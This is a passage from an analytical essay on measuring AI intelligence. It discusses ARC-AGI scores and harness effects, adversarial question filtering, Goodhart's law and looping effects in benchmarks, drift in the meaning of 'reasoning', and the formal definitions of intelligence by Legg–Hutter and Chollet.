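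GPT-6 Astra came out in September and scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. It took notes on the objects and rules of each game in a compact code it had invented, which suggests that it had overcome the weakness ARC Prize saw most often in the spring. By November several models were close to the maximum score. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Listed (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
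|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The size of the "residual gap" depends heavily on the edition of the test. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, is 3.5 points short of a perfect score on the first edition, about 18 on the second and more than 97 on the third. The model appears close to the goal on the edition known in 2024 and far from it on the third, which consists of games, although all three come from the same foundation and serve the same definition of AGI.

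The comparison with Claude Sonnet 5.5 is more favourable to ARC Prize. The two models are almost level on the grids but 70 points apart on the games. So large a gap would be surprising if the games were only a harder version of the grids. The games seem to measure something the grids do not, which is their purpose according to ARC Prize. Some of the gap may come from the harnesses used, which the list does not identify.

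### Two harnesses and the experimenter's regress

Astra's two scores raise a problem that the sociologist Harry Collins described in his studies of physicists. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either Weber's detector was picking up noise or theirs were not good enough. To know whether a detector works, physicists would have to see whether it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether there are waves strong enough to detect, and they need a working detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*.

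Circularity affects research on things that nobody has yet reliably observed, such as a machine with general intelligence. It does not affect routine measurements, where everyone knows what a successful outcome looks like. For example, if a model fails ARC-AGI-3, either the model lacks the ability being tested or the harness prevents the model from using it.

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than through the standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, repeated in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and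 the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores came from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness partly by saying that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. This is a clear case of the regress, since the foundation trusts the harness because of how it believes an AGI would perform, and no AGI exists to test that belief. OpenAI's preference for the adapter has the same problem, because it assumes that a fair test must let a model keep its reasoning.

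Collins thought that scientists escape the regress by negotiation, since experiments alone cannot resolve it. One common answer is calibration. For example, physicists can feed a detector a signal they have made themselves and see whether it registers. Collins replied that this assumes the artificial signal is enough like the real one. ARC Prize's human testers provide a similar calibration, since they show that beings with general intelligence can solve the games. But the testers looked at a screen and remembered what had happened. Nobody has tested a person under the standard harness, where everything except written notes is forgotten after each move, so the calibration covers the games much better than the harness.

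Researchers can also test whether a harness supplies the answers. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The harness helped only in certain games, which is a good reason to exclude such a harness, whatever one believes about AGI. That reason hardly applies to the provider adapter, which uses general features that OpenAI offers to any developer, and Astra got its 99.9% on games that are not public. On this evidence, the higher score is the better estimate of what Astra can do in the games. The standard harness remains useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions.

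ARC Prize drew another conclusion from the Duke result, that perception cannot be what holds models back, because a model that goes from 0% to 97% when given the right strategy must be able to see the board. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues the opposite, that perception rather than planning governs results on ARC-AGI-3. The regress comes up again, because a game that mainly tests how well a model reads a grid of numbers would be a poor measure of general intelligence, however low the scores.

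### Questions chosen because machines fail them

Some test-makers build in a gap between people and machines by throwing out the questions that current models get right. SWAG, a 2018 test in which a program picks the most likely continuation of a scene, was built with software that replaced wrong answers that were too easy to spot. People scored 88% and the best program scored under 60%. Within months, Google's language model BERT reached 86%. The same team then built a successor, HellaSwag, using BERT as the filter, and BERT's score fell below 50% even though it had not become any worse at the task.

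Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in 2025, excluded questions that leading models could already answer. Question writers first had to test their questions on several of these models. The leading models then scored under 10% on the exam, and its makers acknowledged that the low scores were partly a result of this filtering.

Suppose that Model A correctly answers 700 of 1,000 candidate questions and Model B answers 650, including 600 that A also answers. If an examiner discards every question A can answer, 300 remain. A scores 0% on these, while B answers 50 and scores 17%, although B is the weaker model on the original set. The first scores on a filtered test are therefore weak evidence of how capable the models are, or even of which is better. Filtering with several models makes the comparison among them fairer, but a model not used in the filter still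 has an advantage.

Test-makers have a legitimate reason to filter out easy questions, since a test that every model passes can't measure further progress. Later gains on the filtered set are real gains on those questions. But it is a mistake to read the first score as a distance from human ability, because the questions were not drawn at random from everything people know.

ARC-AGI-3 is a milder case. Its rules for selecting games concern people and random players, and they did not require ARC Prize to discard a game because a leading model could solve it. But the designers wanted a wide gap between people and machines at launch. They looked for games that would be hard for machines, and they published a preview and studied how AI systems played it before they settled the final design.

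### What would count as closing the gap

The objection to all such tests is that they can show that AGI is absent but never that it has arrived. Before the games came out, ARC Prize wrote of the gap they would reveal: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." Astra closed the gap on the games, but ARC Prize did not then claim that Astra was AGI. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* takes years of low scores on the second edition as a sign of little progress towards AGI, but argues that even a score of 100% would not show that a system is AGI.

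This is consistent, because passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient, just as a driver must pass an eyesight check but must also be able to steer. ARC Prize had already taken this position at launch, so it is not retreating under pressure. Marcus (2026), writing from outside the foundation, took much the same position in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called Astra's result impressive but not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task", and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

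But if failing a test counts against a system's being an AGI, passing must count at least somewhat in favour. Suppose someone gives a new model a 10% chance of being an AGI, and is sure that an AGI would pass. If a lesser system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance to about 36%. If a lesser system would pass 90% of the time, because its developers have become very good at this sort of test, a pass raises it only to 11%. A failure rules out AGI in either case. So a pass is strong evidence when few lesser systems could manage it, and it matters whether the test-maker treats it that way. Chollet apparently did. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought his forecast for AGI forward.

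In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Chollet and colleagues repeated the statement in January 2026 and concluded that AGI had not been achieved. This criterion answers the objection in principle because the definition stays the same. Each edition of the benchmark is one attempt to create such tasks, and AGI will have arrived when these attempts start to fail.

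It is hard to tell whether designing a task that people find easy and machines cannot do has become impossible, or whether nobody has managed it lately, because the result depends on the designers' effort and ingenuity. It would help to record failed attempts, such as how many ideas for games the designers dropped because the best model solved them at once. A rise in that number from one edition to the next would show that the gap was closing, which no single score can show. It would also help to fix a stopping point in advance, such as a year of well-funded search that finds nothing. Without one, a single odd task could indefinitely delay recognition that a machine has reached AGI. People recognise faces easily because they evolved to, and a machine might be generally intelligent yet lack a specialised ability of this kind.

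The definition may also be less fixed than it looks. Its wording has changed little, but "as efficiently as a human" needs a unit, and ARC Prize chose the number of actions, which counts neither thinking time nor computing cost. During the preview, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* called this measure "foundational" to measuring intelligence in general. The foundation expected that machines would continue to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. After Astra, it admitted that this had not happened. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

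Astra still falls short of humans on cost. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" therefore depends on which resource is counted, and the definition does not specify one. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) cautions more generally that humanlike efficiency is useful evidence about behaviour but should not define good reasoning.

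The next edition will be a better test of whether ARC Prize is keeping its goal fixed. The foundation says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and each improvement helps it make the next. Some versions of these tasks would fit Chollet's criterion, since ordinary people invent games and find better ways to study. But if most people could not do the new tasks either, a model's failure would no longer reveal a gap between machines and humans, and ARC Prize would have changed its goal as well as its test.

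## How training towards a test can change the goal

ARC Prize replaced its tests openly and kept the wording of its goal. A field's goal can also change without anyone announcing it or even noticing, if years of raising scores on tests of "reasoning" change what researchers mean by the word. This problem is different from developers learning to beat a test, and showing that it has happened requires different evidence.

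### Goodhart's law and a shifting target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in an article on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A common example is a school exam, which can be a fair guide to what pupils know while teachers teach the whole subject, but becomes a poor one once they teach only what the exam covers. Everyone may still agree on what a good education is, even though the exam no longer tracks it.

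Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe AI testing in this way with a simple equation:

score = quality + bias + noise / validity

Quality is how good the system really is, which nobody can observe directly. Bias is any predictable gap between score and quality, for example from leaked questions. Validity is highest when the questions are about as hard as the best systems can manage. As a fixed test saturates, validity falls and noise grows. Quality has to mean the same thing throughout, but Esposito and Zhang let it stand for capability, reliability, safety or a mixture, and the equation would be the same even if the field switched from one to another.

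The "circularity problem" that worries Kalaitzidis is a switch of this kind, in which the goal becomes whatever the tests can detect. Business researchers have found a similar habit in managers, which they call surrogation. A manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction starts to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. This can happen even when the manager's pay doesn't depend on the score. Surrogation differs from gaming the survey, because a manager who games it still knows that the score and customer satisfaction are different things.

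### A worked example

Suppose researchers in a field believe that general ability consists equally of solving novel problems and solving routine ones. Routine problems are easier to write, so they carry 80% of the marks on the field's main test. A system starts with a skill of 40 out of 100 at each kind. Developers then train it until its skill at routine problems reaches 90, while its skill at novel ones stays at 40.

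The test score is now 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 90 = 80. Ability as the field defines it is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 = 65. So far this is an example of Goodhart's law, because the test score has risen by 40 points while ability has risen by only 25.

Now suppose researchers see mostly routine problems in their work, and so come to think of them as a larger part of ability. They move their weights halfway towards those of the test, to 35% for novel problems and 65% for routine ones. The target score becomes 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 90 = 72.5.

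| | Novel skill | Routine skill | Test score | Target score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| After training | 40 | 90 | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| After the field changes its weights | 40 | 90 | 80 | 72.5 | 7.5 |

The gap has halved, although no system has changed. Anyone who checked the test against the field's current idea of ability would conclude that the test had become more accurate.

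The shift can also change which research looks promising. Under the original weights, a rival system with a novel skill of 75 and a routine skill of 60 scores 67.5 and beats the first system's 65. Under the new weights, it scores about 65 and loses to the first system's 72.5.

A change of weights can be justified. If the field had found, independently of the test, that people mostly need help with routine problems, that would be a reason to give those problems more weight. The fact that the test contains many routine problems, or that current systems are good at them, is no reason to think they matter more, even if it leads to the same weights.

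### Looping effects

Kalaitzidis compares the shift to what the philosopher Ian Hacking called a "looping effect", in which classifying people changes them, and the changes in turn alter the classification. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2006) gives the example of multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, and some psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition. More and more unhappy people then showed the expected symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Having many personalities became a standard symptom, and therapists tried to bring out more personalities in their patients.

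This was a loop because the patients changed and psychiatrists also revised the diagnosis to fit them. If only the patients had changed, it would have been ordinary feedback, as with the pedometer wearers who walk more. In the worked example, training the system corresponds to the change in the patients, and moving the weights corresponds to the change in the diagnosis.

The comparison is imperfect. Hacking's patients heard about their condition from therapists and television talk shows, and this changed how they experienced themselves. A language model usually gets better at a reasoning test because its developers respond to the test, not because it has been exposed to the idea of "reasoning models". This is still fairly close to Hacking's account, because he insists that institutions and experts take part in these loops along with the people they classify. But the developers' role does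 mean that companies and researchers could break a loop in AI by changing their own habits.

### When benchmarks stood for whole abilities

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, and GLUE, the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". They wrote that such benchmarks are "often elevated to become definitions" of the tasks that matter.

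GLUE's makers chose its tasks by informally asking colleagues for ideas, not by working from a theory of language. They got 30 proposals, removed those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement, and ended up with eight or nine tasks. Yet when Microsoft announced in January 2021 that its model DeBERTa had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, it called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

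Tests have also influenced what researchers work on. Raji and colleagues recount that in the 1960s chess drew AI researchers towards programs that search many moves ahead, and away from other problems and methods. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the lack of a strong benchmark may be part of the reason AI systems still cannot keep learning over long periods. These examples show changes in where effort goes, however, and researchers can neglect an ability for decades without changing what they mean by it.

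After 2021, researchers built harder tests than SuperGLUE, which counts against the strongest version of the loop. If "language understanding" had come to mean a high score on SuperGLUE, they would have declared it solved. They must therefore have had some idea of understanding that SuperGLUE did not fully capture. Kalaitzidis could reply with the more plausible but vaguer claim that the field replaced one set of well-defined problems with another, and that the meaning of "language understanding" drifted towards problems of that general form.

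"Toxicity" is a clearer candidate. *The Benchmark Trap* describes how RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that relies on an automatic scoring tool, became an accepted standard for classifying toxic language despite the tool's known biases. For a developer who uses the benchmark, text is toxic in practice if the tool gives it a high score. But critics could still find fault with the tool, as Daniell did with Wedgwood's clay scale.

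### Kalaitzidis's argument, step by step

The argument of Kalaitzidis has six steps:

1. The makers of a benchmark have to decide what counts as evidence of a capability, so every benchmark contains a theory of that capability.
2. Researchers treat a good score as evidence of the wider capability.
3. Developers compete on scores, so they design systems around what the tests can detect.
4. Researchers gradually come to use the name of the capability for what these systems do, and forget the parts of the original idea that the tests can't detect.
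5. The tests cannot expose the loss, because they rest on the same assumptions.
6. The field therefore runs into limits that it doesn't recognise, and tries to overcome them with more data and more training.

The claim that benchmarks contain theories is hard to dispute. For example, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that tests of common sense have incorporated the assumptions of English-speaking, middle-class people. Developers plainly train for tests, and researchers often generalise from scores to capabilities, although ARC Prize declined to do so with Astra.

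The argument depends mainly on the change in meaning, which Kalaitzidis supports with reasoning and a case but no measurements. The conclusion about invisible limits is also too strong. A test may not reveal its own assumptions, but researchers also learn from users, critics and rival tests with other assumptions. In the argument's main example, three prominent AI researchers noticed such a limit themselves.

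### Auditing a proposal for autonomous learning

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" after deployment, because human experts choose the data and run the training beforehand. They sketch a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them. They suggest comparing it with humans on how many tries it needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

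Kalaitzidis applies a four-step audit to this proposal:

- State the capability. Here it is autonomous learning, meaning learning from the real world without a training process that humans manage.
- Identify the theories behind the claim. One of them is cybernetics, which treats learning as the constant correction of errors through feedback from the surroundings.
- Work out what a system would need if the theory were true. Cybernetics requires live feedback that changes the system's behaviour as it acts.
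- Check whether the proposed tests could distinguish such a system from one that succeeds in a simpler way.

According to the audit, the proposal fails the last check because a system that had practised on thousands of similar games might learn a new one in as few tries as a system that learns from live feedback. It would be better to disrupt the feedback while a system is learning and see whether its learning suffers.

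The audit's objection to counting tries is sound, but other parts of it are less fair. It says the proposed tests cannot vary the conditions that matter, but Dupoux and colleagues ask for tests of the controller in environments that keep changing. It also says the part that learns by acting works from stored experience, whereas the proposal describes an agent that adjusts its actions to feedback from its environment.

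A larger difficulty is that the audit shows only that a test might pass the wrong system, which is an ordinary weakness of tests and doesn't establish a loop. To show a loop, Kalaitzidis would have to compare what "autonomous learning" meant before and after developers began training for such tests. Dupoux and colleagues published their suggestions only in March 2026, which left developers hardly any time to begin such training.

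### Mechanism or behaviour

The audit assumes that a system has a capability only if it produces the right behaviour by the right mechanism. Mechanism matters because a system that succeeds by a shortcut may fail when conditions change. Block's conversation machine, for example, would fail if the conversation ran past the hour its programmers had prepared for.

But a definition by mechanism can also exclude systems that do everything anyone wanted. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) takes reasoning to be logical and systematic thinking, and describes a language model as a Markov process, meaning that its next output depends only on its current state, in this case its input text. Since nothing in this process guarantees logical consistency, Højer concludes that language models perform statistical inference and do not reason. Yet a person whose next thought depends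 on the present state of their brain and senses would fit the same description, and people are not reliably logical either. AI systems have also proved new theorems, such as the Navier–Stokes result mentioned earlier. Someone can still decline to call this reasoning, but then whether a system "reasons" reveals little about what it can do.

Kalaitzidis's framework depends on mechanism less than it first appears to. Disrupting a system's feedback and observing the result is still a test of behaviour, though an unusual one. Kalaitzidis also accepts that the framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions equally well. By that standard, knowing the mechanism matters because it improves predictions.

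Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, takes a middle position, treating capabilities as hidden quantities behind test results, as item response theory does. For a system that solves mazes, an examiner could report the largest maze it reliably solves instead of the percentage it solved. Adding easy mazes to the test would raise the percentage but not the maximum size. In the worked example, this approach would mean reporting 40 for novel problems and 90 for routine ones, and letting readers apply their own weights. The two figures would stay the same if researchers changed the weights, but could shift if they changed what they call "novel".

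### Have "reasoning" and "agent" changed their meaning?

To find out whether a test has changed what researchers mean by "reasoning", a study could collect definitions from before and after the test became influential, and ask judges who don't know the dates to apply them to the same examples of AI output. If the meaning had moved towards the test, some outputs would count as reasoning under the later definitions but not the earlier ones, because the later definitions would leave out requirements that the test can't detect. The change should also be weaker in areas of research that don't use the test. Without that comparison, the study couldn't rule out that a new technology or a real discovery might have caused the change. Counting papers about reasoning would not be enough, because a word can become more popular without changing its meaning.

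Researchers have used software to find changes in meaning by tracking which words occur in similar contexts. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (2020) found that "collaboration" was used similarly to "infrastructure" and "remote" in 2007, but similarly to "social" and "facebook" by 2011. *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022) identified 2,910 changes in papers on language research. One was in "attention", which around 2015 narrowed from its everyday sense to a technical one in neural networks. A new technique explains that change better than any benchmark does. *Drift Inspector* (2026) covered 4,488 papers from EMNLP, a language-processing conference, and found that the share about agents rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2025. This is a change in topic rather than in meaning.

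The best evidence that the meaning of "reasoning" has drifted is a timeline by Højer. In 2020, GPT-3's developers called it a "few-shot learner". Later papers said that prompting a model to write out intermediate steps brings out reasoning, and companies then trained models to produce long written traces. Højer concludes that the word now refers to a format of output. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2025), a review of 258 papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, fits this account. It found that papers often invoke a model's reasoning by mentioning or using step-by-step prompting.

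However, the timeline follows a few influential papers rather than a sample, and researchers' stated definitions have remained demanding. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) still defines reasoning as including solving problems in several steps and generalising across contexts, although it says that researchers often judge reasoning by a model's behaviour. Tests may not have caused this habit. People wrote the logical rules in older AI programs and could read them in the code. Language models contain no such list, so researchers have to rely more on what the models do.

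The definition of "agent" seems to have become looser. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, reports that a leading textbook in 1995 expected an agent to act autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. In 2024 the software company LangChain required only that a language model decide the "control flow" of an application, roughly which step comes next. But researchers were already complaining in 1995 that there was no generally accepted definition, so there is no fixed starting point for measuring the change. There is also no single test that the definition could have moved towards, since Bent describes competing agent benchmarks built on different assumptions. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) argues that much of the new vocabulary renames older concepts.

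*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 303 researchers, suggests that researchers had not come to equate "intelligence" with high test scores. Only 29% considered current language systems intelligent, and the criteria for intelligence that respondents agreed on most were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether opinions had changed.

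If researchers did take the meaning of these words from tests, those meanings might be less precise than the loop suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, often agreed no better with one another than with benchmarks for other capabilities. Someone who knew "reasoning" and "knowledge" only from how models rank on their tests would have trouble telling the two apart.

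## Definitions of intelligence written before any test

A test can shape a field's goal most easily when nobody has written down exactly what the test is for. Some researchers therefore define intelligence mathematically first, without mentioning any existing test, and then derive tests from the definition.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use an analogy with randomness to defend writing the definition before the test. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a limited set of statistical tests. But if "random" meant "passes these tests", someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define the concept as strongly and cleanly as they can, and then improve the tests without redefining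 the concept.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start by defining intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins might be biased, a good agent keeps track of the results and adjusts its guesses.

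The formal definition adds up an agent's rewards over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Environments can involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
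- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program has to run on some particular general-purpose computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Some such rule is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits them equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's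 razor. The objection has some force, since the need for unequal weights does not show that they should depend on simplicity.

Even without a test, the definition ranks some systems. Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess, one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that remembers which actions were rewarded and usually repeats them would score higher. A giant table of prepared answers, like Block's conversation machine, would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about what an agent can do.

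Turning the definition into a practical test is harder because no program can compute K for every environment, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. One approach is to generate random programs, use each as an environment, and average the agent's results. Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which is older and related to the definition, avoids the problem by using a measure of complexity that also counts running time and can be computed. Its questions resemble those in IQ tests, such as continuing the letters a, d, g, j (the answer is m), but a formula determines each question's complexity. People have taken the test, with plausible results. The C-Test shows that researchers can derive a usable test from a definition, although it covers only prediction, not action.

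### How a different computer reverses a ranking

Suppose Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in a maze and nothing in a card game, while Agent B does the reverse. They earn the same in all other environments, so only these two determine which agent scores higher. On the first reference machine, the shortest program for the maze has 3 bits and the shortest for the card game has 5. (Real programs would be much longer.) The maze then has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8, and the card game 2^(−5), or 1/32.

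A second machine's programming language could have a built-in command for dealing cards but none for drawing walls. On this machine, the card game would need 3 bits and the maze would need 5.

| Reference machine | Maze | Card game | A's score from the two | B's score from the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Second | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.031 | 0.125 |

Agent A gets four times as much as B from these environments on the first machine and a quarter as much on the second, although neither agent has changed.

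Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Changing the machine therefore lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most the length of the interpreter. Mathematicians usually give this limit as the reason not to worry about the choice of machine, and it is reassuring when predicting a long sequence, because a poor choice causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But in a weighted sum, a 100-bit interpreter allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30, and no later evidence corrects the change.

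Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, although they also listed objectivity among the definition's virtues. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. The paper studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had proposed earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It is not computable, so nobody can build it, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence as long as the same reference machine defines both the agent and the score.

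If the machines differ, AIXI can score close to the bottom. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action ends all reward permanently, while any other first action brings full reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. By a related method, they show that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

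Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Such an agent would rank higher on every machine, whatever the weights. But for any two agents that behave differently in a way that matters, there is an environment that rewards one agent's choice forever and punishes the other's, starting when their actions differ. With a suitable machine, either agent can therefore rank higher.

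Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural, including one designed to punish AIXI's first move, so these results do not show that ordinary choices of machine produce absurd rankings. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without relying on the judgment that the definition was supposed to replace. One proposal was to average over all machines, weighted by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable average exists. Another is to accept only machines that need only a short interpreter to run a trusted machine's programs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone then has to choose the trusted machine.

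The rule about short interpreters may not even exclude the bad machines. Leike and Hutter describe one that makes AIXI expect to lose all reward if it deviates from an arbitrary policy. AIXI therefore follows the policy unless it expects the policy to earn less than a chosen minimum. If that minimum is one thousandth of the maximum reward, this machine needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

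*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote with Genewein and others, gives a more recent defence of universal intelligence. They repeat that the choice of machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit, but concede that it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from "interesting sources" and training a system to predict it, which leaves open what counts as interesting. They also consider limiting the definition to tasks of current and future human interest, or giving such tasks more weight. For their own forecasts, they describe AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks and use universal intelligence only as theoretical background. This is a sensible use of it, but it means that the standard still comes from human beings.

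### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the first ARC benchmark, also defines intelligence before proposing a test. Chollet objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can increase a system's skill at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge or adding training data. Like Block's machine, a program could rely on stored responses, playing a video game superbly by looking up moves but being unable to do anything else.

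Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, and makes this relative to four things:

- The scope is the set of tasks on which the system is to acquire skill.
- Priors are what the system knows before it meets a task.
- Experience is the practice it gets on the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the system has to go beyond that practice to handle the situations it will meet later.

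If two systems start with similar priors and get similar practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

Chollet's formal definition separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. The system might be an algorithm that trains neural networks, and the skill program a finished network that plays one game. During training, the system receives situations and feedback and produces a program. During evaluation, the program handles new situations without the system's help. Its skill is its average total score over all possible evaluations. Chollet attributes the AI effect to confusing the program with what produced it, for example a chess program with the intelligence of its engineers.

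### Why Chollet ties the definition to humans

Chollet argues that no scope can include everything. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, weighted equally, so one method can be better than another only on some selection of problems. Legg and Hutter say the theorem does not apply to their definition, because they do not weight environments equally. They are right, but Chollet does not claim that real problems are equally likely either, so the dispute is about which unequal weights to use.

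Chollet thinks that human intelligence is much less general than it looks, and compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but cannot survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He concludes that universal intelligence is the wrong goal, and that researchers can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks relevant to humans.

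The tasks in the scope then need weights. Chollet's definition includes a function that assigns a value to reaching a given skill level at each task, and he calls this function the definition's "subjective frame of reference". Changing these values can reverse a ranking, just as changing the reference machine can.

Choosing values that suit humans is easier to defend than choosing a computer at random, because people have reasons to care about some tasks more than others. But it makes the definition depend on facts and preferences from outside mathematics. Researchers would have to decide whether caring for a child counts as much as solving an equation, and Chollet notes that different cultures call different abilities intelligent.

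To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet wants a test to assume only the priors, or knowledge, that humans are born with. He bases these on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that proposes that infants have basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. Psychologists have not settled the exact list, so Chollet says the test should change as they learn more. The test's content therefore depends partly on another field's measurements, and the definition is not complete before the research begins. This dependence is not viciously circular, because psychologists can study infants without using AI benchmarks.

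The definition is also stricter than ARC, the benchmark that came with it. Chollet says that such a test should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. A language model has knowledge from an enormous amount of text, and the percentage of ARC tasks it solves is not adjusted for that knowledge.

Michael Timothy Bennett, in a 2025 overview of AGI, also understands intelligence as adaptation but proposes a different standard for AGI, an "artificial scientist". The proposal is attractive because scientists have to form hypotheses, plan experiments and learn from the results. But Bennett's standard also needs to specify which sciences it covers, because a system that can prove new theorems but cannot plan a laboratory experiment would qualify if the standard covered only mathematics and fail if it included the laboratory sciences.

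### The relativity of AGI

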